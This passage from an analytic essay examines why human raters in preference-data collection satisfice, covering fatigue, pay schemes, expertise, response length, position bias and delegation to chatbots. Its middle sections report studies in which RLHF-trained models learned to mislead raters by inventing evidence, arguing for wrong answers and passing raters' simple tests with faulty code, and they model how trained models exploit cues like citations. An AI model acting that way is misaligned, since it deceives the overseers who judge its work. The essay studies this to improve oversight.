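| Women in politics | Agree/disagree format | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Causes of crime | Agree/disagree format | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| Courts | "Don't know" option | 9.3 | 13.2 |
| Smart leaders | "Don't know" option | 16.6 | 10.7 |

Over the six surveys, three of the differences shrank and three grew, and Kraemer and colleagues found no consistent change. Payment without checks didn't stop satisficing. But this part of the analysis covered only 271 people, split between two versions of each question, so chance alone could shift a figure by up to 12 points, and the experiment might not have detected a moderate rise or fall. The participants had also probably answered many surveys before it began, so any early effects of practice may already have worn off.

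Raters see new responses each time, so they learn the procedure without learning the content. A second group in the experiment was in a similar position, because it answered other questions in the first five surveys and the six test questions only in the last. In that last survey, this group satisficed about as much as people who had seen the questions five times before.

The experiment can't show what happens over an eight-hour shift, because a month between surveys gives people time to recover. In the Gallup experiments, order effects grew with the number of earlier questions, but only after about the first 20. Liu and colleagues name exhaustion as a cause of poor ratings but did not measure it.

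An employer could measure the effect of boredom or tiredness by spreading gold questions evenly over a shift and comparing each rater's accuracy in the first and last hours. A fall in accuracy would point to this effect only if the later pairs were no harder than the earlier ones. Comparing raters who stop early with those who work late would be misleading, because the people who tire fastest may stop first.

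### Motivation that the employer controls

Krosnick expected people who enjoy thinking to satisfice less. Kraemer and colleagues found no significant effect of this trait, called need for cognition, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. Among people new to the questions, the estimates imply that the version of a question affected respondents scoring 6 out of 7 on need for cognition less than half as much, in log-odds, as those scoring 3, though the true difference could be zero.

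Pay and checking should make such traits matter less, because they give even a bored rater a reason to read. I would be surprised if the traits stopped mattering altogether, since extra pay produced only small gains in the proofreading experiment.

 Motivation should therefore still predict satisficing among raters, but much of it now depends on what they think the employer requires.

Ho and colleagues found direct evidence that workers find more errors when they don't know how many they need to find to be paid. They offered some proofreaders $1 for finding at least five errors, and others $1 for finding at least 25% of the errors that other workers found. Each article contained 20 errors, so the two targets were practically the same, but the workers didn't know the total. Those with the percentage target found 1.9 more errors on average.

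A rater who knows the standard exactly has a reason to do just enough to meet it. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that under a fixed pass mark, adding gold questions can reduce a rater's effort. When there are few questions, a rater has to aim well above the pass mark in case of bad luck, but luck matters less when there are many, so the rater can safely aim just above it. The employer then has to raise the pass mark to keep the same quality.

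Pay that rises steadily with measured quality avoids the sharp cutoff of an all-or-nothing bonus. In the model in *How Humans Help LLMs*, the employer loses something because it can only partly observe quality. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts that loss to about a quarter if pay rises steadily, but only to about half with the bonus.

Under either scheme, raters gain only from care that the checks can detect. If every gold question has an obvious answer, a rater can earn full pay without reading the responses to the end.

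## Do raters judge worse when responses are longer or beyond their expertise?

Krosnick's theory predicts that raters will satisfice more when a comparison is harder or when they have less ability. Counting mistakes isn't enough to test this, because raters can also get a hard comparison wrong while doing their best. For example, a rater who doesn't know the mathematics can read every line of a faulty proof and still miss the fault.

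### What makes a comparison hard

A comparison can be hard because the rater has a lot to read or has to check facts elsewhere, because the two responses are close in quality, or because the criteria are vague.

Survey researchers foresaw that long texts and vague criteria would make judging harder, since both fit Krosnick's account of what makes a question difficult. He didn't list closeness in quality between the options, since most attitude questions have no better answer for the respondent to find. Respondents to attitude surveys also rarely need to check outside sources, because they already have their beliefs in memory.

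*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) measured how closeness in quality affects agreement between experts who compare AI systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. Five experts, paid an average of $31 an hour, ranked reports in sets of three, and two experts judged each set. They agreed on 73.1% of pairs for the two systems furthest apart in quality and 55.3% for the two best systems. Some of this gap comes from the method, because the study used the experts' own rankings to decide which systems were far apart.

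Careful raters often disagree about close pairs, and choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses usually does little harm. But responses that are equal in overall quality can still differ in important ways. For example, one may be clear but wrong, and the other correct but vague.

Raters are also inconsistent with their own earlier choices. Ten people who judged pairs for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. Their "slightly better" choices were less consistent than their "much better" ones. This inconsistency makes it harder for employers to catch careless raters by showing them the same pair twice. If careful raters make the same choice 95% of the time, as assumed earlier, it takes 65 repeated pairs to detect someone who guesses on a fifth of them. If they do so 68% of the time, it takes about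 1,100.

The effect of vague criteria is harder to isolate. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), raters took the viewpoint of an imaginary user to compare responses that contained code and were often long. They agreed 94.4% of the time on the original prompts and 40.0% on prompts personalized for that user, though the samples were tiny and the margins of error very wide. The raters also reported that some personalized requests involved technical preferences they didn't fully understand, so a lack of knowledge was part of the problem.

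Exact rules don't always help. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were. Their detailed rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

Raters may lack the facts to apply even clear criteria. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives the example of someone who has to judge code in a programming language they don't understand and may fall back on the code's style. Mikhailov and colleagues' raters could check facts, and the researchers had chosen most of the English prompts because they required no specialist knowledge. These raters declared a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of comparisons, but on overall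 quality in only 13.8%. Perhaps most pairs were equally truthful, or the raters couldn't find the false claims.

### What raters do with longer texts

Kraus and Kroll warn that long or complex tasks lead to more errors from fatigue, and they suggest dividing the work into small chunks. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had already tried this in *LongEval*, using summaries that averaged just over 200 words, of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. They compared two ways of judging whether a summary was faithful to its source. In one, raters gave the whole summary a single score. In the other, they judged each clause separately, and the summary's score was the share of clauses they judged faithful.

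Raters agreed much more closely when they judged individual clauses than when they scored whole summaries. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation of their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. But this doesn't show that raters became more accurate, because averaging over clauses reduces the spread even if raters guess. If each rater tossed a coin for every clause in a 20-clause summary, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 11 points, which is still less than the 18.5 points for whole summaries of the stories.

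Krishna and colleagues also found that raters could judge a random half of the clauses and still rank the summaries much as they would after judging all of them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means identical. Reading a random half of a text may therefore be enough when it contains many errors, but this works less well when a summary has only one or two.

Raters who skim don't choose at random which half of the text to read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. They paid 300 people on Prolific $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of responses. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

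The raters seldom skipped the beginning of a response but skipped more and more words toward the end. They skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognize the worse response early and stop reading it. Stopping early is weak satisficing, but it may be sensible if the opening is bad enough to decide the comparison.

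Raters who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words (58%) as raters who disagreed (57%). Skipping may have done no harm, but agreement doesn't establish this, because two raters who both skip the ending will both miss an error there and may agree on the wrong response.

The experiment also didn't test very long responses. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the material, so no response had more than 338 words. They measured where raters skipped relative to the length of each response, so we can't tell whether raters read a smaller share of longer ones. The data are public, so other researchers could check this, at least for short and medium responses.

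Time on task varies widely between studies. The 21 raters for *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute per judgment on average, whereas Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports. But the first figure excludes pauses of more than 30 seconds, and someone reading a long paragraph without touching the mouse may be counted as pausing. The tasks and raters also differed too much for the comparison to show much about the effect of length.

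Even within a study, extra time doesn't necessarily mean extra effort. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), raters who listened to responses took 136 seconds per comparison, since a recording takes a fixed time to play, while those who read them took 79. Both groups found the task about equally difficult. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the median time to label a tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine as the work went on, but speed was unrelated to agreement. With texts that short, people may get faster through practice without skipping anything.

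### More errors without less effort

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that raters can make more mistakes without trying less hard. People judged a small language model's work from before and after it was trained on a reward that imitated human judgments. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two possible answers was right, and received $3 if they were correct and $1.50 if they were wrong. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

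Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built from judgments of the same kind of task and the other with a reward model built from general preference comparisons. The table shows the raters' error rates and how often they approved a wrong response.

| Task and reward | Errors before training | Errors after | Wrong responses approved before | Wrong responses approved after |
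|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but it made wrong responses more convincing. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong can't explain the increase.

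Wen and colleagues checked whether the raters had put in less effort. On the questions, they used the full three minutes before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests. The extra errors therefore didn't come from a drop in effort.

This check doesn't rule out satisficing, though, because the raters may have used the same shortcuts throughout. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program and kept them simple. Wen and colleagues imitated this habit by rewarding the programming model for passing two simple tests. After training, even faulty programs could pass every test that a rater wrote. Raters who relied on a few simple tests therefore caught fewer errors than before, although they were working just as hard.

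With the task-specific reward, the raters got 58.5% of the questions wrong, whereas strong satisficers who choose at random would get half wrong. The model's arguments must therefore have misled people, whether they examined the arguments closely or accepted them because they sounded plausible. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented or selected evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

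The time limit also makes the result harder to interpret. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take over 15 minutes to read at an average speed. In the three minutes allowed, a rater could read less than a fifth of a passage. Even a motivated and knowledgeable rater would have had to search for the relevant part and might not have found it.

Krishna and colleagues' results suggest how well people can judge long texts with more time. They planted errors in summaries of stories about 5,200 words long, such as a wrong name or a misplaced "not", and asked raters whether particular clauses were faithful to the story. The raters, who were paid for the time they took, were right in 93% of their judgments. Planted errors are easier to detect than a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, so we can't attribute the whole difference to time.

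### Experts and crowd workers

If raters miss errors because they don't know enough, experts should do better. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared experts with crowd workers, who are recruited online for small tasks. The researchers converted both groups' choices into Elo ratings, a type of score used in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. Based on the crowd workers' choices about accuracy, correct short answers were rated 963 and short answers with several major factual errors 955, which means the correct answer would win only 51% of the time. The experts were good at spotting factual errors, but they missed some and had a stronger preference for longer answers.

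We can't tell from this comparison why the crowd workers did so badly. They may not have known the facts, or they may not have bothered to check them. Experts can differ from crowd workers in pay, pride and selection as well as knowledge.

Experts can also disagree with each other. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) argues that non-experts can't reliably judge whether an answer is correct, so the study hired experts in seven fields. In the fields with more than one expert, agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.52 in biology, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each field had at most three experts, so one person with unusual views could change these figures considerably.

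In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write documents at three levels of quality for 30 realistic legal tasks. Practising lawyers compared pairs of documents without lists of criteria, and also scored documents using such lists. Their comparisons matched the intended quality order 66.9% of the time, while their scores matched it 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long.

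Dividing a judgment into small parts made it slower and, by this measure, less accurate. The lists may have left out some differences in quality that the lawyers noticed when they compared whole documents. The "correct" order was only the one Yang and colleagues had intended, although a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience had reviewed the method. Without a comparison group of non-lawyers, we can't tell how much legal training helped.

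### How to separate inability from low effort

Wen and colleagues changed the responses while keeping pay and time limits the same. To separate inability from low effort, researchers need to keep the responses the same and vary the pay. They could give the same pairs to similar raters, randomly assign each rater a low or high bonus for correct choices, and set no time limit. If the high bonus raises accuracy, at least some raters had been putting in less effort than they could. If raters offered the high bonus read for longer but are no more accurate, they probably lack the necessary knowledge.

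It's important to record reading time as well as accuracy. If a bonus doesn't make raters read more, it may be too small, and we could learn nothing about their ability from unchanged accuracy. Planting errors in the responses would let us know for certain which response in each pair is better.

One group of raters could have a strict time limit, to show how much accuracy falls when people want to read more but can't. Another group could get the knowledge they lack, such as a short expert note on whether a chemical treatment for damp walls works. If the note helps much more than money or time does, inability was the main problem.

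A lack of expertise can also reduce effort, because a rater who can't judge a proof has little reason to read it. We can extend the earlier reading-time example to an expert and a novice who each need six minutes to read a pair of responses once. With unlimited reading, the expert's accuracy approaches 90% and the novice's approaches 60%. The table shows each rater's best reading time and resulting accuracy as the value of a correct choice, measured in minutes of effort, increases.

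| Value of a correct choice | Expert's reading time | Expert's accuracy | Novice's reading time | Novice's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 70% | 0 minutes | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 80% | 0 minutes | 50% |
| 90 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 83% | 2.4 minutes | 53% |

When a correct choice has the lowest value, the novice chooses without reading and looks lazy. But tripling that value raises the novice's accuracy by only three percentage points, compared with 13 for the expert. An employer who saw only the reading times might offer the novice more money, when it would be better to give the pair of responses to someone else.

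Krosnick's theory covers only some of the errors that come from lack of knowledge. A novice whose low ability leads them not to read the responses is satisficing by his definition, but one who reads everything and still chooses wrongly is not, so the theory doesn't cover errors that remain at full effort.

The basic pay experiment is feasible. If a high bonus raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, researchers would need about 290 choices at each level of pay to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. This figure assumes independent choices, so researchers would need more if each rater judged many pairs.

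### Does education still matter?

Survey researchers usually measure ability by education. In the Gallup experiments, order effects were much smaller among people with some college. An employer who hires only graduates, as HelpSteer3 did for its science comparisons, excludes most of this variation.

Education may be an even weaker measure of raters' ability if the employer also uses an entry test. Applicants with little schooling will pass only if they are unusually good at the work, while some well-educated applicants will pass with more modest skills. The less-educated raters who are hired could therefore be just as accurate as the rest. If education and errors were unrelated in such a workforce, that wouldn't show that ability is unimportant.

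Subject expertise is a better measure of raters' ability, and it fits Krosnick's idea that people have more ability if they have often thought about a topic. But it depends on both the rater and the text, so an employer can change a rater's ability by assigning a different pair of responses.

Hwang and colleagues compared experts' judgments at two levels of familiarity with the topic. The experts first judged reports on questions in or near their own fields, then on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. Their overall preferences matched an AI judge's on 65.0% of the 60 pairs in the first set and 57.3% of the 75 pairs in the second. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance, and agreement with an AI judge doesn't measure accuracy.

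In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 cases where they and the AI judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. They more often accepted the AI's view on questions near their field, while on their own topics they more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion. Deeper knowledge seems to make raters harder to persuade, which would help them resist convincing wrong answers like those that misled Wen and colleagues' raters.

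None of these studies varied difficulty, ability and motivation together, so we can't tell from them whether the three factors multiply in raters, as Krosnick suspected. A proper test would need experts and novices, short and long responses, and low and high pay, in all eight combinations. Detecting a three-way interaction as large as the ten-point pay effect above would take 16 times as many choices as detecting the pay effect itself, or roughly 9,400. At seven minutes per comparison, that is about 1,100 hours of rating.

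## Which survey shortcuts reappear, and which are new?

Krosnick listed six ways survey respondents save effort. Some depend on features that a preference comparison lacks, such as a statement to agree with. The table gives each one's closest counterpart and a sign an employer could look for.

| Behaviour in surveys | Counterpart in a preference comparison | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first acceptable answer | Favouring the response read first | Choices change when the two responses swap places |
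| Acquiescence | None, unless the screen suggests a verdict | Raters accept wrong suggestions |
| Endorsing the status quo | None, unless raters know which response comes from the current model | The preference disappears when the employer removes the label |
| Non-differentiation | Giving a response the same score for every quality | Scores stay equal when a response has one planted fault |
| Saying "don't know" | Declaring a tie or skipping the pair | Raters declare ties on pairs with a planted error |
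| Mental coin-flipping | Choosing at random | Raters choose differently when they see a pair again |

### Does the first response have an advantage?

The best-documented human figures show raters favouring the second response, whereas Krosnick's explanation for printed lists implies that they will favour whichever they read first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a predecessor of the HelpSteer3 dataset in which three to five raters judged each pair. The second response won 41.6% of the pairs, the first won 36.5%, and the rest were tied. Excluding ties, the second response won 53% of about 7,100 pairs. A fair coin would produce a majority that large less than once in a million tries.

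Chance is therefore a poor explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger language models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may have favoured the response they had read most recently. The raters also scored each response for helpfulness before comparing them, and the second response got the higher score in 39.3% of pairs, against 33.9% for the first. This gap is about as large as the gap in preferences, as we would expect if the second responses were better. But the raters could see both responses while scoring them, so the responses' positions could have influenced the scores too.

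Random ordering would remove the first explanation. According to *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time in data with randomised positions. If the raters saw the responses in that random order, position had no overall effect on their choices. But if the researchers shuffled the responses only afterwards, before showing them to AI judges, the result would be about 50% however biased the raters were.

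Even if the true figure is 50%, raters could be using two opposite shortcuts that cancel out, as could have happened in the Gallup experiments. Researchers would also need about 16,000 choices between responses shown in random order to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 2.2 points in the Gallup surveys.

The task may keep position effects small, because a rater who has to score both responses and justify a choice can hardly ignore one of them completely. Position could matter more when raters only pick a winner, or when they choose among four responses and have to scroll to see the last.

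### Ties and equal scores

A tie between two responses is as ambiguous as a "don't know" answer in a survey. The HelpSteer2 raters couldn't declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make raters look for small differences. Raters could still say that neither response was valid, or skip a pair they felt unable to judge.

A tie option might have hidden some real differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This doesn't prove that they had looked more closely, because raters who see no difference will also agree if they all pick the longer response. In the remaining cases, the raters' choices cancelled out, so making them choose added little information.

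Some raters will use a tie option to avoid reading, but removing it forces raters who see no difference to invent a preference. An employer therefore has to decide which error is worse. The multilingual raters who called nearly three-quarters of pairs equally truthful may have been avoiding the reading, or they may have seen no difference.

Non-differentiation can occur only where raters score several qualities. The HelpSteer2 raters scored correctness and coherence, but also complexity and verbosity, on which an excellent response can score low. A rater who gives every response a 4 on all of these scales is probably not using them properly. Equal scores are therefore somewhat easier to interpret than in Krosnick and Alwin's survey, where all thirteen qualities of a child were desirable.

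Scoring each response before comparing them also gives raters a new way to save effort. A rater who has given one response a 4 for helpfulness and the other a 3 can choose the higher-scored one without further thought. In HelpSteer2, differences in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with preferences. But careful raters would produce the same pattern, because they usually prefer the response they find more helpful.

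### One screen or two?

The layout of the questions can change raters' answers. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues paid 917 people in late 2022 to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet under each layout. The table shows how often people labeled a tweet as hate speech or as offensive language.

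| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators found the least hate speech and the least offensive language when both options were on a single screen, which took the fewest clicks. Someone who had ticked one box there could move on without considering the other, much as a survey respondent stops at the first acceptable answer. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, found less offensive language when it was the second task than when it was the first. Kern and colleagues suggest that they were tired by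 then.

However, Kern and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In that experiment, people labelled 40.0% of tweets as offensive on a single screen, but only 35.4% or 33.8% on two screens, depending on the order. The single screen raised the figure there but lowered it in the later experiment. Satisficing may explain part of this, but it doesn't predict whether a change of layout will raise or lower the figure. We also can't tell which layout gave the most accurate labels, because people disagree about what counts as hate speech.

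Employers face the same kind of decision when they collect preference comparisons. For example, moving the HelpSteer3 scores for correctness and clarity to separate screens might well change both. Kern and colleagues also found that models trained on labels from different layouts performed differently.

Judgments can also depend on what the rater saw just before. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found in three datasets that an item's label was related to the previous item's label. After a poor text, a rater may score the next one higher by contrast, or lower because their standard has shifted. Such effects should be weaker when raters compare two responses than when they score each one separately, because a general shift in generosity applies to both responses.

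More recently, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposed that developers vary the order of items to measure these effects. In the most thorough version of the proposal, raters would also repeat 20% to 30% of their judgments after one or two weeks, and researchers would interview 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their decisions. These and other checks would roughly double the cost of data collection. The interviews would be especially useful for testing satisficing theory because it concerns the thinking behind a choice.

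### Agreeing with a suggestion

Acquiescence doesn't arise in an ordinary comparison, because the rater has to pick one text over another and has no statement to agree with. But it can return if the employer has an AI system suggest a verdict and asks the rater to confirm it.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied this kind of work with 2,784 people on Prolific. The participants checked figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled these suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. Participants randomly assigned to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them.

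Kern and colleagues note that respondents sometimes give a false answer to reduce the burden of a survey. Survey researchers know this shortcut well, though it isn't in Krosnick's list. If answering "yes, I own a car" leads to ten questions about the car, some owners will say no. An employer can create the same temptation for raters, for example by demanding a long explanation only when they choose "much better". Raters who want to save time would then choose "slightly better" even when the difference is large.

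Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for good performance, but it had no consistent effect. Attitudes toward AI, recorded in a separate survey a week earlier, predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. People who were sceptical of AI detected more errors, so people may accept suggestions out of trust as well as to avoid work.

Time measurements from another experiment also suggest that people follow a model's advice out of trust. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on which opinions differ, and some of these people saw suggestions from a language model. They often adopted the suggestions and felt more confident, but they worked no faster than those without them. If they had accepted the suggestions mainly to save effort, they would probably have finished sooner, unless reading the suggestions took up the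 time they saved.

The influence was large enough to distort tests of the model. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the model's score on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model appeared far more accurate because the people reviewing its work had moved toward its answers. It therefore makes sense to collect a rater's own choice before showing any AI assistance, as the *PrivacyAlign* researchers did.

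Raters are even less likely to favor the status quo, because they usually don't know where a response came from. They might favor it if an employer asked whether a new model's response was better than "our current response". Employers can easily prevent this by hiding the source.

### Why guess when one response is longer?

Some raters may choose at random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated only 68% of their own choices. A random choice between two responses is repeated half the time, so this result would fit raters who chose at random on 64% of the pairs and always repeated their choices on the rest. The 64% is an upper limit, because careful raters also change their minds about close pairs.

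A paid rater who may have to defend a choice has a better shortcut than picking at random. In a few seconds, the rater can see which response is longer, has more headings or cites more sources, and give that as the reason. Questionnaire answers offer few such cues, because survey researchers write the options themselves, usually keep them short, and don't want to make one more appealing than another. Raters, by contrast, compare responses from a language model that developers may already have trained to write what raters choose.

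Citations are a useful test case because raters can either treat them as a surface cue or use them to check a claim. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed two collections of comparisons between AI-written answers to scientific questions in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. In SciArena, 102 researchers made 12,249 usable comparisons of responses by 23 models. ResearchQA had 169 comparisons, made by 31 people with PhD-level training. Raters in both collections had access to the cited sources.

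Hou and colleagues estimated how each feature related to the raters' choices, holding the other measured features constant. The table shows how many percentage points a response's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other response on that feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the response | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citations spread over more sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
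| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between text and reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| More content that the other response lacks | +4.2 | No significant effect |

If two SciArena responses are otherwise equally likely to win, having one standard deviation more citations is associated with a drop in a response's chance of winning from 50% to 46.5%. These experts didn't just reward the response with the most citations.

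Hou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even experts are "not immune from lazy or heuristic assessments" of citations. Their data are compatible with this but don't establish it. A rater might dislike many citations because they interrupt the text, or because the rater looked them up and found that they were padding. The penalty for mismatches suggests that at least some raters noticed missing references, which requires reading more than the opening paragraph. The analysis is also purely correlational and uses no record of which sources the raters opened.

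A more direct test would change only the citations. Hou and colleagues did this with AI judges, for instance by giving the listed papers wrong publication years or scrambling the words in their titles. Researchers could show the altered versions to human raters and record which links the raters open, to distinguish those who check the sources from those who merely like to see them.

### Longer and more confident responses

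The effect of length in the same table ranges from roughly zero to 21 points. Part of this variation may come from the models that wrote the responses. Every ResearchQA pair compared the same two models, so if the better one also wrote longer responses, length would seem to influence raters even if they ignored it. In the SciArena analysis, which covered many models and adjusted for differences between them, the effect of length was not significant.

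Raters also differ in how strongly they prefer longer answers. In Mikhailov and colleagues' multilingual comparisons, people who judged Hindi responses chose the longer one especially often, but with only fifteen raters for seven languages, that could reflect the taste of one or two people. In *Style Over Substance*, experts preferred longer answers more strongly than crowd workers did, the opposite of what we would expect if only people without the relevant knowledge relied on length. Some raters may sincerely want the extra detail.

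The best way to isolate a cue is to change it while keeping the content constant. Hosking and colleagues (2023) did something similar with confident tone in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, using language models to write more and less assertive responses. Raters were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive ones. Models then made more obvious mistakes than current ones do, but the method still works. It would also work for formatting, because an employer can add headings and bullet points to a response without changing its claims.

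### When a good cue goes bad

Relying on a surface cue can be sensible. Suppose that one response in each pair is correct and the other is wrong, and that 60% of correct responses cite sources but only 30% of wrong ones do. A rater picks the response with citations, and guesses when both or neither have them. The probability of choosing correctly is

accuracy = 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.30) / 2 = 65%

With this simple rule, the rater gets this accuracy in seconds, without reading either response. A rater who would otherwise have guessed does much better.

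The rule works only because citations are more common in correct responses. Now suppose that developers train the model on these raters' choices. Responses with citations win more often, so the training rewards citations. Adding a citation is much easier than finding the right answer, and the model can do it whether or not the answer is right. If the new model adds citations to nine-tenths of the responses that would have lacked them, 96% of correct responses and 93% of wrong ones will have them. The rule's accuracy falls to

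accuracy = 0.5 + (0.96 − 0.93) / 2 = 51.5%

Correct responses still cite sources slightly more often, but citations are now almost useless as a cue to correctness. The rater still relies on them and chooses as quickly as before. Since raters seldom learn which of their choices were wrong, they have little reason to stop using this rule.

If the trained model adds a cue more often to wrong responses than to correct ones, a rater who follows the cue will do worse than one who guesses. This may partly explain why Wen and colleagues' raters did worse than guessing in one experiment.

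Some cues are harder for a model to imitate than others. A model can attach a citation to any claim, but it can't make a real paper support a false one, so a rater who reads the paper has better evidence than one who counts citations. Reading the paper, however, takes the effort that the cue was supposed to save. Cues that a rater can judge at a glance are usually easy for a model to produce, so they are the most likely to lose their value.

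In most surveys, the options don't adapt to respondents' shortcuts. If respondents tend to pick the first option on a list, researchers can randomise the order. This also counters position effects in preference comparisons, but it doesn't help with length or tone, because a response has the same length and tone wherever it appears.

### Letting a model do the rating

A rater can avoid the work by pasting the prompt and both responses into a chatbot and asking which is better. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate, associated with work by Veselovsky and colleagues, that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. That estimate is a starting point rather than a current rate. It also concerns writing, where a chatbot saves a lot of typing, whereas a preference comparison may require only a click.

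Many employers ask raters to explain their choices, partly to make sure that they have read the responses. This makes careless choices harder to justify, but it also gives raters more reason to delegate the work to a chatbot, which can write a plausible explanation in seconds.

Delegating to a chatbot should also become more attractive as responses get longer. Suppose the rater in the earlier reading-time example, who values a correct choice at 30 minutes of effort, can consult a chatbot instead of reading. The chatbot takes one minute for any pair and is right 70% of the time. If the rater doesn't mind breaking the rules and doesn't expect to be caught, they will do best to read responses of up to about 350 words and delegate anything longer.

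At 350 words, delegating to the chatbot lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%. At 720 words, the rater in that example is no more accurate than the chatbot, and beyond that length the employer would get more accurate choices from raters who cheat. Delegation takes so little effort that it is an extreme form of strong satisficing, but it doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. The employer could still object that it paid for human judgment and received AI judgment, which it could have bought for less itself.

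AI judges and human raters weigh citations differently. In Hou and colleagues' SciArena analysis, all four AI judges preferred citations spread over many sources more strongly than the human researchers did. On ResearchQA, people strongly penalised mismatched references, but the AI judges did not show the same strong effect. If raters had delegated those comparisons to AI judges, the data would have contained AI preferences labelled as human.

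Employers can make it harder for raters to delegate the work to a language model by blocking copy and paste or showing the text as an image. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* notes that such measures reduce language model use but don't eliminate it. Raters can still take a screenshot, and many current chatbots can read one.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from a setting with these precautions. The researchers recruited 165 people in the United States to label texts for published studies, disabled copying and pasting, and checked for bots. The workers agreed less with the studies' human labels than language models did. If most of them had secretly used a good model, their labels should have been closer to the models' labels, so they probably did much of the work themselves. But the experiment had no group that was free to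 copy the text, so we can't tell whether the precautions made the difference.

Delegation to a chatbot is also hard to detect from a rater's choices alone. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, three language models agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time. Two raters who delegate to different chatbots may therefore agree with each other more often than either agrees with an honest colleague. Gold questions with a serious error near the end would catch a rater who skims, but a chatbot processes the whole text and may well find the error.

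## Is low effort the right explanation?

A rater who picks the longer of two responses within ten seconds may be saving effort, or may just like long answers. A rater who changes their choice when shown the same pair again may have read carelessly, or may never have had a preference. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so we need to know what each one predicts when raters try harder or judge under different conditions.

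### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When pay or time increases | When the same rater repeats the comparison | What else would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Choices change | Choices often change, unless the rater follows a fixed cue | Removing the cue |
| Sincere taste | Choices stay the same | Choices stay the same | Very little |
| No opinion | Choices remain unstable | Choices often change | Almost anything |
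| Preference constructed on the spot | Choices still depend on context | Choices change if the context does | A new order or wording |
| Different readings of "helpful" | Raters still disagree | Choices stay the same | A clearer definition |

Inability is another rival, since raters who lack the knowledge to judge a response will make mistakes however hard they try.

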